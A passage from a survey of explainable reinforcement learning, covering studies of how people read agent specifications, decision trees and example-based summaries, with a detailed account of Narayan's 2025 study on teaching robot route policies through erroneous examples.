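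On average, they answered the yes-or-no questions correctly only 45 per cent of the time. They tended to approve the specifications, so they did better on sound ones than on faulty ones. People who already knew formal methods were especially likely to be overconfident.

The specifications were precise and short enough to read, but participants still failed to see the consequences. A decision tree could cause the same problem. A reader can see from the tree exactly what the paddle will do in the current frame, but must imagine the next 40 frames to see that the paddle will miss the ball. Bastani and colleagues needed a computer to find such a miss in their own Pong tree.

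### Correcting an agent and working with it

The experiments with concept bottlenecks show that correcting a concept value can correct the action. But the right values came from a simulator or the researchers, so the experiments provide little evidence about whether ordinary users could make such corrections. A user would have to notice the mistake among all the displayed concepts, often while the robot was moving.

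Better information about an agent can be a burden when people work with it in a team. In 2021, Paleja and colleagues had people work with an AI teammate in the block-building game Minecraft and gave some of them explanations of its policy. The explanations made people more aware of what their teammate was doing. This awareness helped novices, although the additional information also required effort from them. Experienced players performed worse with the explanations, probably because reading them took more attention than the information was worth.

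This is a more realistic test than asking people to trace a path through a tree, because participants had something else to do at the same time. It also suggests that results from one group of users may not apply to another. Qian and colleagues tested people who had studied reinforcement learning, Anderson and colleagues excluded anyone who had taken an AI course, and Towers and colleagues recruited members of the public online, so their findings cannot simply be combined.

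### Teaching a policy by example

People can also judge an agent from examples of its behaviour, without seeing its rule, but the choice of examples matters. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports a study in which 82 people recruited online judged the abilities and weaknesses of several agents from short visual summaries. Some summaries showed only one kind of moment, such as situations that the agent met often or in which it was uncertain, and others combined several kinds. The results favoured the combined summaries, because an agent may look competent in common situations and fail in rare ones.

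*Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (Narayan, 2025) treats the task more like a school lesson. Participants had to learn how two robots chose routes through small grid worlds. One robot delivered packages and avoided mud, and the other could pick up a skateboard to reduce the penalty for moving. Coloured shapes replaced the mud and other features, so people could not rely on what they already knew.

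The method assumes that the robot follows the route with the highest total reward, and that the reward is a weighted sum of features such as steps taken and mud crossed. Every demonstration then rules out some possible weights:

$$w \cdot (\mu_{\text{shown}} - \mu_{\text{other}}) \ge 0$$

Here $w$ is the list of weights, and $\mu_{\text{shown}}$ is a count of the features along the route shown, with later features counting for less. $\mu_{\text{other}}$ is the same count for a route the robot could have taken instead.

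Suppose each step carries a penalty of 1 and the robot walks six steps around some mud that it could have crossed in four. Ignoring the discount for later steps, the extra penalty for crossing the mud must be at least 2. If the robot crosses the mud in another example to avoid a detour of four additional steps, the extra penalty is at most 4. These two well-chosen examples narrow the penalty to between 2 and 4, and a learner can use that range to predict routes in grids they have never seen.

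All participants saw the same demonstrations and received corrections when they made mistakes. In the practice questions, one group predicted the robot's route, a second also explained their reasoning, and a third first had to find the error in a wrong route. Research on mathematics teaching suggests that studying errors helps students remember what they learn, so Narayan tested the participants again one to two days later.

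Of 39 participants, 30 returned for the second test. The groups did not differ significantly in either test. Those who had explained their reasoning or corrected errors improved slightly between the tests, while the others got slightly worse. Narayan suggests that the new methods improve retention, but the differences in improvement were not significant either (p = 0.59 for the number of correct routes). With 8 to 12 people per group in the second test, such differences could easily be due to chance. Narayan estimates that a proper test would need 20 to 40 people per group.

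Most participants who gave written explanations weighed benefits against drawbacks, for instance saying that a detour to a certain shape was "not worth it". They generally predicted routes better than participants who copied earlier examples or just restated the task. Reasoning this way may improve predictions, or people who are good at such puzzles may tend to reason this way.

No group saw the robot's weights or a decision tree, so the experiment cannot show whether people learn more from examples than from a readable rule. Lee and colleagues had found earlier that ordering the examples from easy to hard and giving feedback both improved predictions. Examples are also practical because people do not need to read code or know what a network's inputs are.

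Narayan's method selects examples using reward weights that the researchers already know, and assumes that the robot acts optimally for them. With a PPO agent, however, researchers may not know what goal the agent has learned. Demonstrations of the CoinRun agent in its training levels, for example, would have fitted both "it heads for the coin" and "it runs to the right". A learner could have predicted every move in those levels and still wrongly expected the agent to turn back for a coin that someone had moved.
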